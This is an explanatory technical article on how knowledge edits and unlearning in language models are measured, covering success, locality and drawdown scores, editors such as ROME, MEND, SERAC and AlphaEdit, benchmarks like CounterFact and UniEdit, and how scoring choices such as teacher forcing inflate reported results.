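# Measuring success, locality and drawdown when editing or unlearning knowledge in language models

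## What a knowledge edit is and why it needs three scores

A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a trained language model that makes it give a new answer about one chosen fact, without full retraining. Developers want these edits because models go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that finished training in 2019 and might still favour Theresa May as the UK's prime minister after Boris Johnson took office. A related operation, unlearning, aims to remove knowledge without replacing it. Either operation can disturb far more than its target, so researchers measure three things: whether the target changed, whether related facts that should stay the same did, and how much general performance the model lost.

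The running example here is a false edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Tests of editing often use false facts because the base model (the model before the edit) is unlikely to give the new answer already.

### How one change reaches other answers

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it might give "Paris" 0.90 and "Rome" 0.01. It writes by choosing a token, appending it and repeating the calculation. The probabilities are computed from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. The same weights help produce its answers about the Louvre, French grammar and long division, and there is no separate table of landmarks that an engineer could correct instead.

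Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that matter most to a factual answer. They ran the model on a prompt, ran it again with noise on the subject's name so that the answer usually failed, and then restored internal states in the noisy run to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring a middle-layer feed-forward block at the last token of the subject's name raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, against 1.6 for an attention block at the same token. Meng and colleagues treat one weight matrix $W$ in such a feed-forward block as a store that takes a key, a vector that represents the subject, and returns a value, a vector that carries facts about the subject.

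On that picture one can calculate the spillover. Let $k_1$ be the Eiffel Tower's key and $v_1$ a value that would lead to "Rome". The simplest update that makes $W$ return $v_1$ for $k_1$, in the form that Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, give it, is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_1 - Wk_1)\,k_1^\top}{k_1^\top k_1}.$$

Now put in the Louvre's key, $k_2$. The output for the Louvre moves by

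$$\Delta k_2 = (v_1 - Wk_1)\cdot\frac{k_1^\top k_2}{k_1^\top k_1}.$$

If both keys have length one and their dot product is 0.3, the Louvre gets 30% of the push the tower got. It gets none only if the two keys are at right angles, which is unlikely for two famous landmarks in Paris. Whether 30% is enough to flip the answer depends on how strongly the model favoured "Paris" before the edit.

The disturbance may also reach abilities that have nothing to do with landmarks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a model's internal vectors vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. They divide the change that an edit causes along a direction, $c_k$, by the usual size of the signal there:

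$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of sample inputs and $\sigma_k$ (a singular value) grows with the spread along that direction. In layer 30 of the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest $\sigma_k$ was about 4,922 and the smallest 0.0000385. A change of the same absolute size is therefore over 100 million times larger, relative to the normal signal, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. This is an argument about fragility. Ren and colleagues do not assume that the weak directions carry meaning, so the mathematics alone cannot establish that abilities suffer. Their experiments point that way, though: methods that edit weights consistently damaged core abilities, and a simple system that looked up the new fact and left the weights alone did better in every condition they tried.

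### The kinds of editor

The most obvious editor is **fine-tuning**, which means resuming ordinary training on the new fact. It computes a gradient (how each weight should move to make "Rome" likelier) and takes small steps until "Rome" is the most likely answer. With a single example the model tends to overfit, so it may miss rewordings of the question and change its answers to unrelated questions. A penalty for departing from the base model on other text helps with the second problem but can make the edit less successful. When Mitchell and colleagues edited the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the penalty cut the average rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 0.125 to 0.109, but edit success fell from 0.80 to 0.36.

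A **learned editor** is a separate network that turns the raw gradient into a better update. The best-known is MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The full gradient is hard to process because a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries. But for a single example and token position, the gradient is the product of two vectors. MEND's small networks take in those two vectors, 20,000 numbers in all, and return two new ones whose product becomes the edit. The networks are trained so that the edited model gives the new answer a high probability on a reworded question and its output changes little on a randomly drawn unrelated input. In the GPT-J test, MEND reached a success of 0.88 with a perplexity rise of 0.031.

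**Locate-then-edit** methods pick out a few weight matrices linked to a fact and compute the change directly. ROME, from the GPT-2 XL study by Meng, Bau and colleagues, edits one middle layer. It averages the subject's key over about 50 short random contexts and searches for a value that makes the model produce the new answer. It then writes the pair into the matrix with a version of the update above, weighted to disturb other stored keys as little as possible. ROME handles one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to thousands of facts in one update with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J.

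*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a safeguard for facts that an edit should preserve. It estimates their keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, stacks the keys in a matrix $K_0$, and projects the update $\Delta$ with a matrix $P$ so that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, which removes the part of the update that would have acted on those keys. The guarantee covers only the sampled facts, and only approximately, because the method treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. In the paper's own results, the score for neighbouring facts still fell from 89.5 to 67.9 after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, so preservation needs to be tested even when a method is designed to guarantee it.

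**External-memory** editors leave the base model's weights alone. SERAC, from Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, wraps the base model in three parts:

- a memory, which stores each edit as text;
- a scope classifier, a small network that estimates whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit (the set of inputs whose answers the edit should change);
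- a counterfactual model, a second language model, usually small, that answers as though the stored edit were true.

The classifier scores each question against every stored edit and takes the highest score. If that score is at least 0.5, the counterfactual model receives the question together with that edit and writes the answer. Otherwise, the base model answers exactly as before. For example, "Where would I go to climb the Eiffel Tower?" might score 0.93 and get the answer "Rome", while "Where is the Louvre?" might score 0.08 and go to the base model.

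With this design, locality depends mostly on the classifier. With ten simultaneous edits on ordinary question answering, SERAC scored 0.986 for success and disagreed with the base model on 0.9% of out-of-scope questions, while MEND scored 0.823 and disagreed on 18.7%. On a fact-checking task, the classifier was right about only 70.6% of the out-of-scope claims that closely resembled an edit, which can differ from it by a single figure, such as 105,000 deaths instead of 111,000. SERAC also needs a dataset of edits to train on, its memory grows with use, and the quality of its answers within the scope of an edit is limited by the counterfactual model that generates them.

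### How unlearning differs

Unlearning has no definite right answer like the "Rome" of an edit. If a developer wants a model to lose all knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Rome" is just a wrong answer, and a model can reply "I don't know" with the knowledge fully intact. The natural reference is a model that never saw the material to be forgotten, which is called the forget set. Forget quality is how closely the altered model resembles this reference model. The other two questions carry over with little change. The model should keep its knowledge of a retain set, which may include closely related facts, and should still do everything else about as well as before.

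### Why two scores are not enough

For the tower edit, answering the first question means testing the model on the edited prompt and some rewordings of it. Answering the second means testing it on neighbourhood prompts, which cover similar facts about other subjects, such as the location of the Louvre. Answering the third means testing it before and after the edit on tasks unrelated to landmarks, such as arithmetic or coding.

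Take an invented test with 10 prompts about the tower, 20 about landmarks outside Rome, and 100 general questions that have nothing to do with Rome, of which the base model gets 70 right. Here is how four useless models would do:

| Edited model | New answer given (of 10) | Neighbours unchanged (of 20) | General questions right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left untouched | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| Gives "Rome" to every question | 10 | 0 | 0 |
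| Gives "Rome" to every landmark question | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Keeps short factual answers, cannot reason | 10 | 20 | 5 |

The unedited model fails only on edit success, the model that places every landmark in Rome fails only on neighbours, and the last model fails only on general performance. Removing any one column would therefore give at least one of these models a perfect score.

Real models come surprisingly close to these caricatures. On CounterFact, a collection of false facts that Meng, Bau and colleagues built to test ROME, GPT-2 XL without any edit scored 22.2 for efficacy (success on the exact edited prompt) and 78.1 on neighbours. The figures are not 0 and 100 because both scores compare the probabilities of two answers, and the base model sometimes prefers the false one. An editor can also appear to do little damage because it barely edits. In the GPT-J test that Mitchell and colleagues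 ran for MEND, an earlier learned editor called KE raised perplexity by 0.068, about half as much as plain fine-tuning, but its edit success was only 0.01.

Fine-tuning had the opposite problem in the ROME experiments. Fine-tuned GPT-J scored 100 for efficacy and 96.6 on rewordings, but its neighbour score fell from 83.0 to 10.3 because it gave the new answer for nearly every neighbouring subject too. MEND had the same problem on a smaller scale. After an edit to the name of Mexico's president, a model also gave that name for the vice president.

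For the fourth model, the evidence of lost ability is good, but the evidence that short answers survive is messier. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editors on three models. Performance on eight general tasks, including reasoning and summarization, tended to fall as edits accumulated, even though the edited models could recall the new facts well. Suresh and Hariharan found a sharper contrast in Llama 3 8B after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits. Its probability scores were 99.3 for efficacy and 69.0 on neighbours, in line with the original paper, but its generated text was incoherent, which could not be seen from those scores. They traced part of the problem to a text-generation function in the released code. Replacing it seemed to repair the unedited model's output but not the edited model's, and they could not determine whether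 the rest was another bug or real damage.

More recent comparisons also support the need for the third score. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that editing thousands of facts at once with MEMIT or AlphaEdit substantially degraded mathematical reasoning, sentiment analysis and inference, and *FisherEdit* (2026) reports noticeable drops for AlphaEdit on coding and hard science questions. Each paper promotes its own editor, so its results for rival editors warrant some caution. Suresh and Hariharan, who had no editor to promote, also found that Llama 3 8B lost general ability, mostly beyond about 5,000 edits.

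Even three scores are incomplete if they cover only final answers. *CRANE* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, points out that existing editors suit models that answer directly, while newer models first write out a chain of reasoning that the standard tests don't check. A model could answer "Rome" even though its reasoning still puts the tower in Paris.

### Where the criteria came from

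The criteria predate the editing of facts in large language models. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) set three requirements for patching a single mistake in a neural network. The patch had to take effect (reliability), change the network's outputs on other inputs as little as possible (locality), and be efficient in running time and memory (efficiency).

Their first experiment used an image classifier with a test error of 6.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They made 1,000 independent edits, each assigning a random and usually wrong label to one test image, and measured the error over the whole test set before and after. They called the average absolute difference drawdown. The editors under comparison were different rules for turning gradients into weight changes:

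| Editor | Drawdown | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3.8% | 98.8% |
| RMSProp | 1.77% | 100% |
| Adam | 19.4% | 100% |

RMSProp and Adam had the same success rate, but Adam's drawdown was eleven times as large. The success rates are high partly because Sinitsin and colleagues tuned every editor to succeed at least 95% of the time and then looked for the least drawdown. They also applied each editor to whichever part of the network suited it best. RMSProp's drawdown of 1.77% comes from editing one group of layers, and editing the whole network raised it to 2.29%.

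Here, one number measured both locality and general performance. Edits did most of their damage to images from the same class as the edited one, which already suggested that one number was not enough. An average over ten classes dilutes this local harm, and an average over everything a language model can do would dilute it much more.

Mitchell and colleagues carried the criteria into language models with MEND. They added generality, the requirement that an edit to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" also work for "Who is the UK PM?", and they folded it together with reliability into a single edit success score:

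$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\;\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\text{edited}}(y \mid x') = y'\}.$$

Edit success is the fraction of correct answers across the edited question and its rewordings, so four right out of five gives 0.8. An answer is correct when the model's most probable answer is the intended one. Drawdown came to mean a loss of accuracy or a rise in perplexity, but the later SERAC paper used the word for any disagreement with the base model on out-of-scope inputs. Drawdown figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

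*SCAN* (2026) still scores reliability, generality and locality, with general ability as a separate fourth item, and *KLOD* (2026) uses much the same list. Neither list includes efficiency.

### KL divergence and teacher forcing

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. With $p$ for the base model and $q$ for the edited model, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

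Suppose that after "The Louvre is in the city of" the base model gives Paris 0.8, Lyon 0.1 and Rome 0.1, and the edited model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The divergence is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.1\ln 1 + 0.1\ln 0.25$, or about 0.24. Two identical distributions would give zero. The divergence reflects the shift towards Rome, which a test that compares only the top answers would miss because Paris is still the most probable. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.32, so the order of the models matters. Sinitsin and colleagues, and Mitchell and colleagues after them, put the base model first.

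Teacher forcing is a way of scoring answers longer than one token. At every step, the evaluator feeds the model the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. The usual score, as given in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), is the fraction of positions where the model's top prediction matches the target token.

Suppose the target is "Rome, Italy", which has three tokens ("Rome", the comma and "Italy"). The edit has failed, and the model would write "Paris, France" on its own. At the first position, it wrongly predicts "Paris". The evaluator supplies "Rome" anyway, and the model correctly predicts a comma. Given "Rome,", it then predicts "Italy", as almost any model would. The token-level score is two out of three, or 0.67, even though the model still places the tower in Paris. Exact match on the whole answer would give 0. *KLOD* uses the token-level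 score for its edits and measures locality by how often the edited model's token predictions agree with the base model's.

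## Choosing the facts and the test prompts

Before making an edit, an evaluator has to decide which answers should change and which should not. In the SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues use two sets of test inputs for each edit $e$. The in-scope set $I(e)$ pairs inputs the edit should affect with the answers the model should now give. The out-of-scope set $O(e)$ needs no reference answers, because the evaluator only checks whether the edited model's outputs still match the base model's.

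For the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the test prompts could be:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Set | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | $I$ | Rome |
| Paraphrase | Which city would you visit to see the Eiffel Tower? | $I$ | Rome |
| Another name for the subject | La Tour Eiffel stands in the city of | $I$ | Rome |
| Entailed question | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | $I$ | Italy |
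| True or false | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | $I$ | False |
| Neighbourhood prompt | The Louvre is in the city of | $O$ | Same as before |
| Other fact about the subject | Whose company built the Eiffel Tower? | $O$ | Same as before |
| Fact about the new answer | Which river runs through Rome? | $O$ | Same as before |
| Unrelated text | A paragraph on photosynthesis | $O$ | Same predictions |

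It can be hard to tell whether an edit should change the answer to a question. Suppose an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. "What is the most famous monument in Paris?" has a different subject from the edit, but if the base model answers "the Eiffel Tower", that answer should change. Whether the tower's ticket sellers now speak Italian depends on whether the edit means that the tower moved last week or that it has always stood in Rome. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and they use the dataset to define it. The same edit can therefore score differently on two benchmarks without either being wrong.

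With several edits, the combined scope is the union of the separate ones:

$$S(e_1,\dots,e_k)=\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} S(e_i).$$

If a second edit moves the Louvre to London, the Louvre can no longer serve as a neighbourhood prompt for the tower. The inputs affected by a batch of edits are the union of those affected by each edit, but the correct answers can depend on the combination. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, give an example from MQuAKE-3K, a benchmark of multi-step questions. One edit makes Lou Pearlman a citizen of India, and another makes Taloga the capital of India. The capital of Pearlman's country should be New Delhi after the first edit alone and Taloga after both, so the evaluator has to work out the correct answers from the whole batch.

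### The two standard datasets

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is a set of questions that editing researchers borrowed from work on extracting facts from text. One record holds a question with its new answer, a rewording and an unrelated question. The rewordings come from back-translation, in which a program translates the question into another language and back again. In one record the question is "Who is the Sun Public License named after?", with the target "Sun Micro Devices". The rewording is "The Sun Public License has been named for whom?" and the unrelated question asks which continent Mount Whillans is on.

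The unrelated questions are a weak test because they are a random sample. Meng and colleagues tested seven editors on GPT-2 XL with 10,000 zsRE records. Before editing, the model answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly, so it didn't hold most of the listed answers to begin with. After editing, the figure stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%. Plain fine-tuning lowered it by one point, but the same kind of fine-tuning lowered the same model's score on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts from 78.1 to 40.4. The two datasets score answers differently, so the drops aren't strictly comparable, but the random questions clearly failed to detect a lot of the damage.

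CounterFact has 21,919 records, covering 20,391 subjects and about 34 relations (such as the city a landmark is in, or the sport a person plays). Meng and colleagues built each record as follows:

1. They took a true fact from ParaRel, an existing collection that comes with handwritten sentence templates for each relation. For the tower, the fact is that it stands in Paris.
2. They drew a false target from the answers that other subjects have for the same relation, so a city replaces a city.
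3. They filled one template with the subject to make the edit prompt, and two others to make paraphrase prompts.
4. They searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects that share the true answer, and sampled ten neighbourhood prompts about them. For the tower, these might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.
5. They added prompts that invite a longer text, along with Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property, to compare the text with.

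Spillover is most likely for close neighbours like these, but all ten share the old answer, so they don't test whether the edit disturbed landmarks in Berlin. Prompts also recur across records. Ten prompts per record would come to 219,190, but CounterFact has only 82,650 in total, so the average prompt seems to appear in two or three records. Error bars that treat every answer as independent will be too narrow.

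The false targets address a problem in earlier benchmarks, which often tested answers to which the model already gave a high probability. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.45 and "Rome" 0.40, a small change is enough to flip the answer, but at 0.90 and 0.01 the edit must change the probabilities much more. False facts are usually closer to the second case. On 1,000 CounterFact records, Zhang and colleagues found that the unedited Llama 3 8B gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in only 9.2% of cases.

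False targets also have drawbacks. No database lists what would follow if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, so someone has to work out the entailed answers. Overwriting a famous truth may be a different task from correcting an obscure mistake, which is what most developers would want an editing method to do.

### Easy and hard prompts

An in-scope prompt is hard if the model has to reason from the edit to reach the answer, and an out-of-scope prompt is hard if it closely resembles the edit. "What team does Messi play for?", an example from the MEND paper, is an easy out-of-scope prompt for an edit about the UK's prime minister, because an editor can damage much of the model's knowledge of British politics without changing its answer about Messi.

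Mitchell and colleagues built a dataset called QA-hard by keeping the zsRE edits and making the test prompts harder. For the in-scope prompts, they used existing programs to generate entailed questions, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" for an edit that makes Johnson the UK's prime minister. These questions were usually understandable but not always grammatical. They also generated true-or-false questions, using the edit's answer in the true ones and a random alternative in the false ones.

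To choose out-of-scope prompts, they ranked the other questions by their similarity to the edited one, using a sentence-embedding model, which gives questions with similar meanings similar vectors. They skipped the nearest 50, because these might be rewordings of the edited question, which belong in $I$, and sampled from the next 50. For example, when the edit concerns the class of the ship USS Lawrence, the hard prompt is about USS Sumner.

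A fixed cut-off at 50 is crude. A common question could have more than 50 rewordings in the data, while for a rare one the fifty-first neighbour may already be remote. Still, the harder prompts made a large difference. These are the results for ten simultaneous edits to T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters:

| Editor | Success, ordinary prompts | Success, QA-hard | Out-of-scope answers changed, ordinary | Out-of-scope answers changed, QA-hard |
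|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.572 | 0.321 | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| MEND | 0.823 | 0.478 | 18.7% | 25.5% |
| SERAC | 0.986 | 0.913 | 0.9% | 2.8% |

MEND's measured success fell by more than 40% when the test used harder questions about the same kind of edit, so a success score is hard to interpret without a description of the test prompts.

Other facts about the edited subject are also hard test cases. Zhang and colleagues built FINE-KED, which pairs each of 3,085 edits with a question about one such fact. For example, an edit to the name of Mitch McConnell's father comes with a question about McConnell's citizenship. On Llama 3 8B, ROME cut the share of these questions answered correctly from 80.9% to 53.0%. Its score on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts fell only from 85.9 to 77.3, partly because the model passes those prompts by merely ranking the true answer above the false one.

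Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rate how similar the two relations in each pair are, and sorted the pairs into 1,501 easy, 827 middle and 757 hard ones, with the most similar relations in the hard group. The ratings don't predict damage very well. Llama 3 8B answered 56.8% of the easy questions and 47.8% of the hard ones after ROME edits, but 68.1% and 67.8% after AlphaEdit edits.

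For in-scope prompts, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit also updates the facts it implies. *SUIT* (2025) reports tests on 100 single edits to well-known subjects, in which AlphaEdit scored 1.000 on questions that use another name for the subject but only 0.210 on logical consequences of the new fact. Testing only aliases would have missed this failure. RippleEdits takes the related facts from Wikidata, which may be incomplete or out of date, so an answer marked wrong is occasionally correct.

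### What the model knew before the edit

Success on an edit prompt is only evidence of editing if the base model would have failed. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, checked three common datasets of real facts with Llama 2 7B and found that it often wouldn't have:

| Accuracy on the evaluation questions | WikiData-recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
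|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 47.40% | 37.49% | 61.35% |
| After FT-L (fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes) | 56.30% | 53.82% | 66.70% |
| After ROME | 97.37% | 96.86% | 95.91% |

Taken alone, the 66.70% for FT-L on WikiBio suggests that two edits in three worked. A fairer number is the share of the original errors that the editor fixed. If $A_0$ is the accuracy before editing and $A_1$ the accuracy after, and if no edit spoils an answer that was already right, that share is

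$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}=\frac{0.6670-0.6135}{1-0.6135}\approx 0.14.$$

FT-L fixed about one error in seven. For ROME the same calculation gives 0.89, so the high scores shrink less, but they do shrink.

Huang and colleagues' benchmark, HalluEditBench, tests only on mistakes that the model has made. They collected 143,557 facts from Wikidata, spread over 26 topics in nine domains, and dropped any with more than one correct answer. For example, Canada has diplomatic relations with both India and Greece, so either answer would be correct. They turned the rest into questions, asked each model and kept the ones it got wrong. This gave 12,619 errors for Llama 2 7B, 13,210 for Llama 3 8B and 14,366 for Mistral 7B, from which they sampled about 2,000 per model.

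Each error comes with five types of test:

- **Efficacy** repeats the question that the model got wrong, so the score before editing is zero by construction.
- **Generalization** uses rewordings, yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and reversed questions.
- **Portability** asks questions that need up to six steps of reasoning.
- **Locality** asks about other facts with the same subject, such as OpenAI's chief executive when the edit concerns its chief scientist.
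- **Robustness** tells the model for up to ten turns that its answer is wrong, and measures how often it holds to the corrected fact.

Some editors did much worse here than on the older datasets. FT-M, another form of fine-tuning, had scored at least 99.98% on all three, but it corrected only about 60% of the verified errors in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEMIT dropped by a similar amount. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, since the facts are different too, but it gives reason to doubt near-perfect scores on unfiltered data.

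Evaluators should test the base model on every in-scope prompt before the edit, not just the edit prompt, because whether a model "knows" a fact depends partly on how one asks. In HalluEditBench, the unedited models failed every efficacy question but answered some of the reworded and multi-step versions correctly. Huang and colleagues found that comparing results with this baseline sometimes reversed the conclusion about an editor. For example, GRACE, a memory-based editor, had nearly the best efficacy, but models did worse on the generalization questions after being edited with it than they had before.

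### UniEdit

*UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest benchmark of this group, with 311,142 edits drawn from Wikidata across 25 domains, from astronomy to sports science. Each edit has one in-scope and one out-of-scope prompt. Most earlier benchmarks use few relations and test a few kinds of prompt separately. UniEdit also combines these kinds, so one question may use an alias, reverse the relation and require several steps.

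It also has an explicit rule for scope. Chen and colleagues treat a fact as a link between two entities and build each test question from a chain of up to four linked facts. A question is in scope if its chain includes the whole edited fact, and out of scope if the chain includes only the subject, the relation or the answer, or none of them. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the chain out as a sentence, and automatic checks and human reviewers look for mistakes. The rule works because the target facts are true, so the answers to the entailed questions are already in Wikidata. It would fail for a false edit on questions like the one about the most famous monument in Paris.

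True targets bring back the problem of prior knowledge. Before any edit, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.68 on UniEdit's edit prompts and 51.81 on its in-scope questions. After editing, the scores were:

| Editor | Edit prompts | In-scope questions | Out-of-scope questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.68 | 51.81 | 100 |
| ROME | 75.81 | 51.38 | 95.12 |
| GRACE | 99.92 | 51.89 | 99.97 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.09 | 55.10 | 98.72 |
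| SERAC | 98.96 | 83.66 | 84.25 |

The table shows no sign that ROME's or GRACE's edits carried over to related questions, although a reader who didn't see the first row would conclude that about half of them did.

Chen and colleagues found that combining several kinds of prompt made in-scope questions harder for most editors. Out-of-scope questions often got no harder when they needed more steps, probably because a longer, more roundabout sentence has less in common with the edit. Evaluators who want hard out-of-scope prompts should therefore look for overlap with the edit rather than complexity.

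### What to fix before the first edit

The first things to settle are the source of the facts and the date they were retrieved. The date matters for facts that change, such as who holds a job, and Huang and colleagues give theirs as September 8, 2024. A model is more likely to be wrong about obscure facts, while for famous facts it knows more related facts that it could lose.

Whether to use true or false targets depends on the purpose of the test. Testing whether an editor can correct mistakes requires true targets that the model gets wrong. False targets are better for testing whether an editor can overwrite an answer to which the model assigns high probability, and they make it easier to distinguish the edit's effect from prior knowledge. An average over both kinds of target would be hard to interpret.

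Filters have to run separately on each model. Zhang and colleagues screened the same-subject facts in FINE-KED with GPT-J, which answered 87.6% of the resulting questions correctly before any edit. Llama 3 8B answered 80.9% correctly and GPT-2 XL 65.8%. But separate filtering gives the models different test sets, so any comparison between them should be limited to the facts that pass the filter for all of them. Researchers can drop relations with several correct answers, as HalluEditBench does, or keep them and test whether the other answers survive the edit, as UniEdit does.

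Learned editors need training data, and test questions similar to that data can inflate their scores. In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, MEND's efficacy on zsRE rose from 75.9 to 99.4 when they trained it on other zsRE questions. Training it on CounterFact lowered its score on neighbouring facts from 37.9 to 5.5. Splitting the data by subject, and not just by question, prevents the most direct leakage. Zhang and colleagues report the overlap between their editor's training subjects and the edited ones, which was 1.39% for FINE-KED and 6.33% for CounterFact.

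The edits in a batch also need to be separate from each other. CounterFact has more records than subjects, so a large batch may edit the same subject twice. A neighbourhood prompt for one edit may also be about the subject of another. The evaluator should search the batch for these overlaps and either drop the affected prompts or move them into $I$ with the right new answer.

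## Scoring whether the target fact changed

After choosing the prompts, the evaluator runs the edited model on the in-scope ones and scores its answers. There are several ways to score them, and these can give completely different results for the same model.

### One edit under several scores

Suppose an editor has tried to move the Eiffel Tower to "Rome, Italy". The evaluator gives the edited model the edit prompt and two rewordings, with these invented results:

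| Prompt | Probability of "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" | Most probable answer | Text the model writes if nobody cuts it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 0.80 | 0.05 | Rome, Italy | Rome, Italy, which is in Paris, France |
| First rewording | 0.03 | 0.02 | London, England | London, England |
| Second rewording | 0.10 | 0.60 | Paris, France | Paris, France |

Mitchell and colleagues' edit success score is the share of these prompts, counting both the edit prompt and its rewordings, on which the model's most probable answer is the intended one. Here only the edit prompt passes, so the score is 0.33. The more rewordings a benchmark has per edit, the more this average reflects generalization. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits the score into reliability, which covers only the edit prompt (1.00 here), and generalization, which covers the rewordings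 (0 here).

The CounterFact scores from Meng and colleagues ask for less. Let $o^*$ be the new answer, $o^c$ the old one and $p_i$ the edit prompt of record $i$. The efficacy score over $N$ records is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[P(o_i^*\mid p_i)>P(o_i^c\mid p_i)\big],$$

and the paraphrase score is the same calculation on the rewordings. In the example, efficacy is 1.00 and the paraphrase score is 0.50. The first rewording passes because "Rome" has 3% and "Paris" has 2%, although the model puts the tower in London.

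Meng and colleagues also report the average margin, $P(o^*)-P(o^c)$, which they call the magnitude. It is 0.75 on the edit prompt and $(0.01-0.50)/2=-0.245$ on the rewordings. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, MEND had a paraphrase score of 65.4 with an average margin of 12.2 percentage points, while ROME had a score of 96.4 with a margin of 62.7. The margin helps, but it compares only two answers, so a third could be more probable than both unless the new answer has more than half of the total probability.

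A model can score well on edited facts even when editing has badly damaged its ability to generate text. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits and got an efficacy score of 99.4 and a paraphrase score of 77.0. But a measure of how varied the model's word sequences were, which drops when text becomes repetitive, fell from 622.4 to 293.9. They describe the result as complete generation failure.

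For a target of $m$ tokens, token accuracy under teacher forcing is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_y p(y\mid x,\,y^*_{<j})=y^*_j\Big].$$

Here $y^*_{<j}$ stands for the correct earlier tokens. The model gets all three tokens right on the edit prompt, and two out of three on each rewording if only the first token is wrong. The average is then 0.78, even though the model answers only one question in three correctly. The method also saves compute. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator can join the question to the target answer and get all the predictions from a single pass through the model, whereas free generation needs a new step for every token.

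In free generation, the model continues from its own tokens, and the evaluator compares the text with the target or asks another language model whether it is correct. Exact match on the full text gives 0 in this example, because even the good answer goes on to contradict itself. Cutting every answer after three tokens removes the contradiction and raises the score to 0.33.

A paper's formula doesn't always show which of these the code computes. Yao and colleagues define reliability as the accuracy of the most probable answer, but later researchers describe the pipeline behind such scores as teacher forcing with token matching.

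### The Mirage of Model Editing

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of the near-perfect success reported in editing papers came from the scoring. They built a benchmark called QAEdit from the question-answering datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which some editing methods need, and reworded the question. In one of the 19,249 records, the question is who Grete Stern was married to and the target answer is "Horacio Coppola". Yang and colleagues scored each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing, which left 12,715 for Llama 2 7B Chat, 10,213 for Mistral 7B and 10,467 for Llama 3 8B.

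They then scored single edits in two ways:

| Test choice | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | The question after task instructions |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own tokens |
| End of the answer | At the length of the target | At a natural stop, such as a full stop or line break |
| Scoring | Share of matching tokens | A language model judges the answer right or wrong |

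The six editors covered four groups. FT-M is fine-tuning, MEND a learned editor, and ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods. GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and store edits in added memory modules. These are the average scores on QAEdit over the three models (two for MEND, which isn't compatible with Llama 3 8B):

| Editor | Edited question, usual test | Edited question, realistic test | Rewording, usual test | Rewording, realistic test |
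|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| MEND | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ROME | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| MEMIT | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| WISE | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

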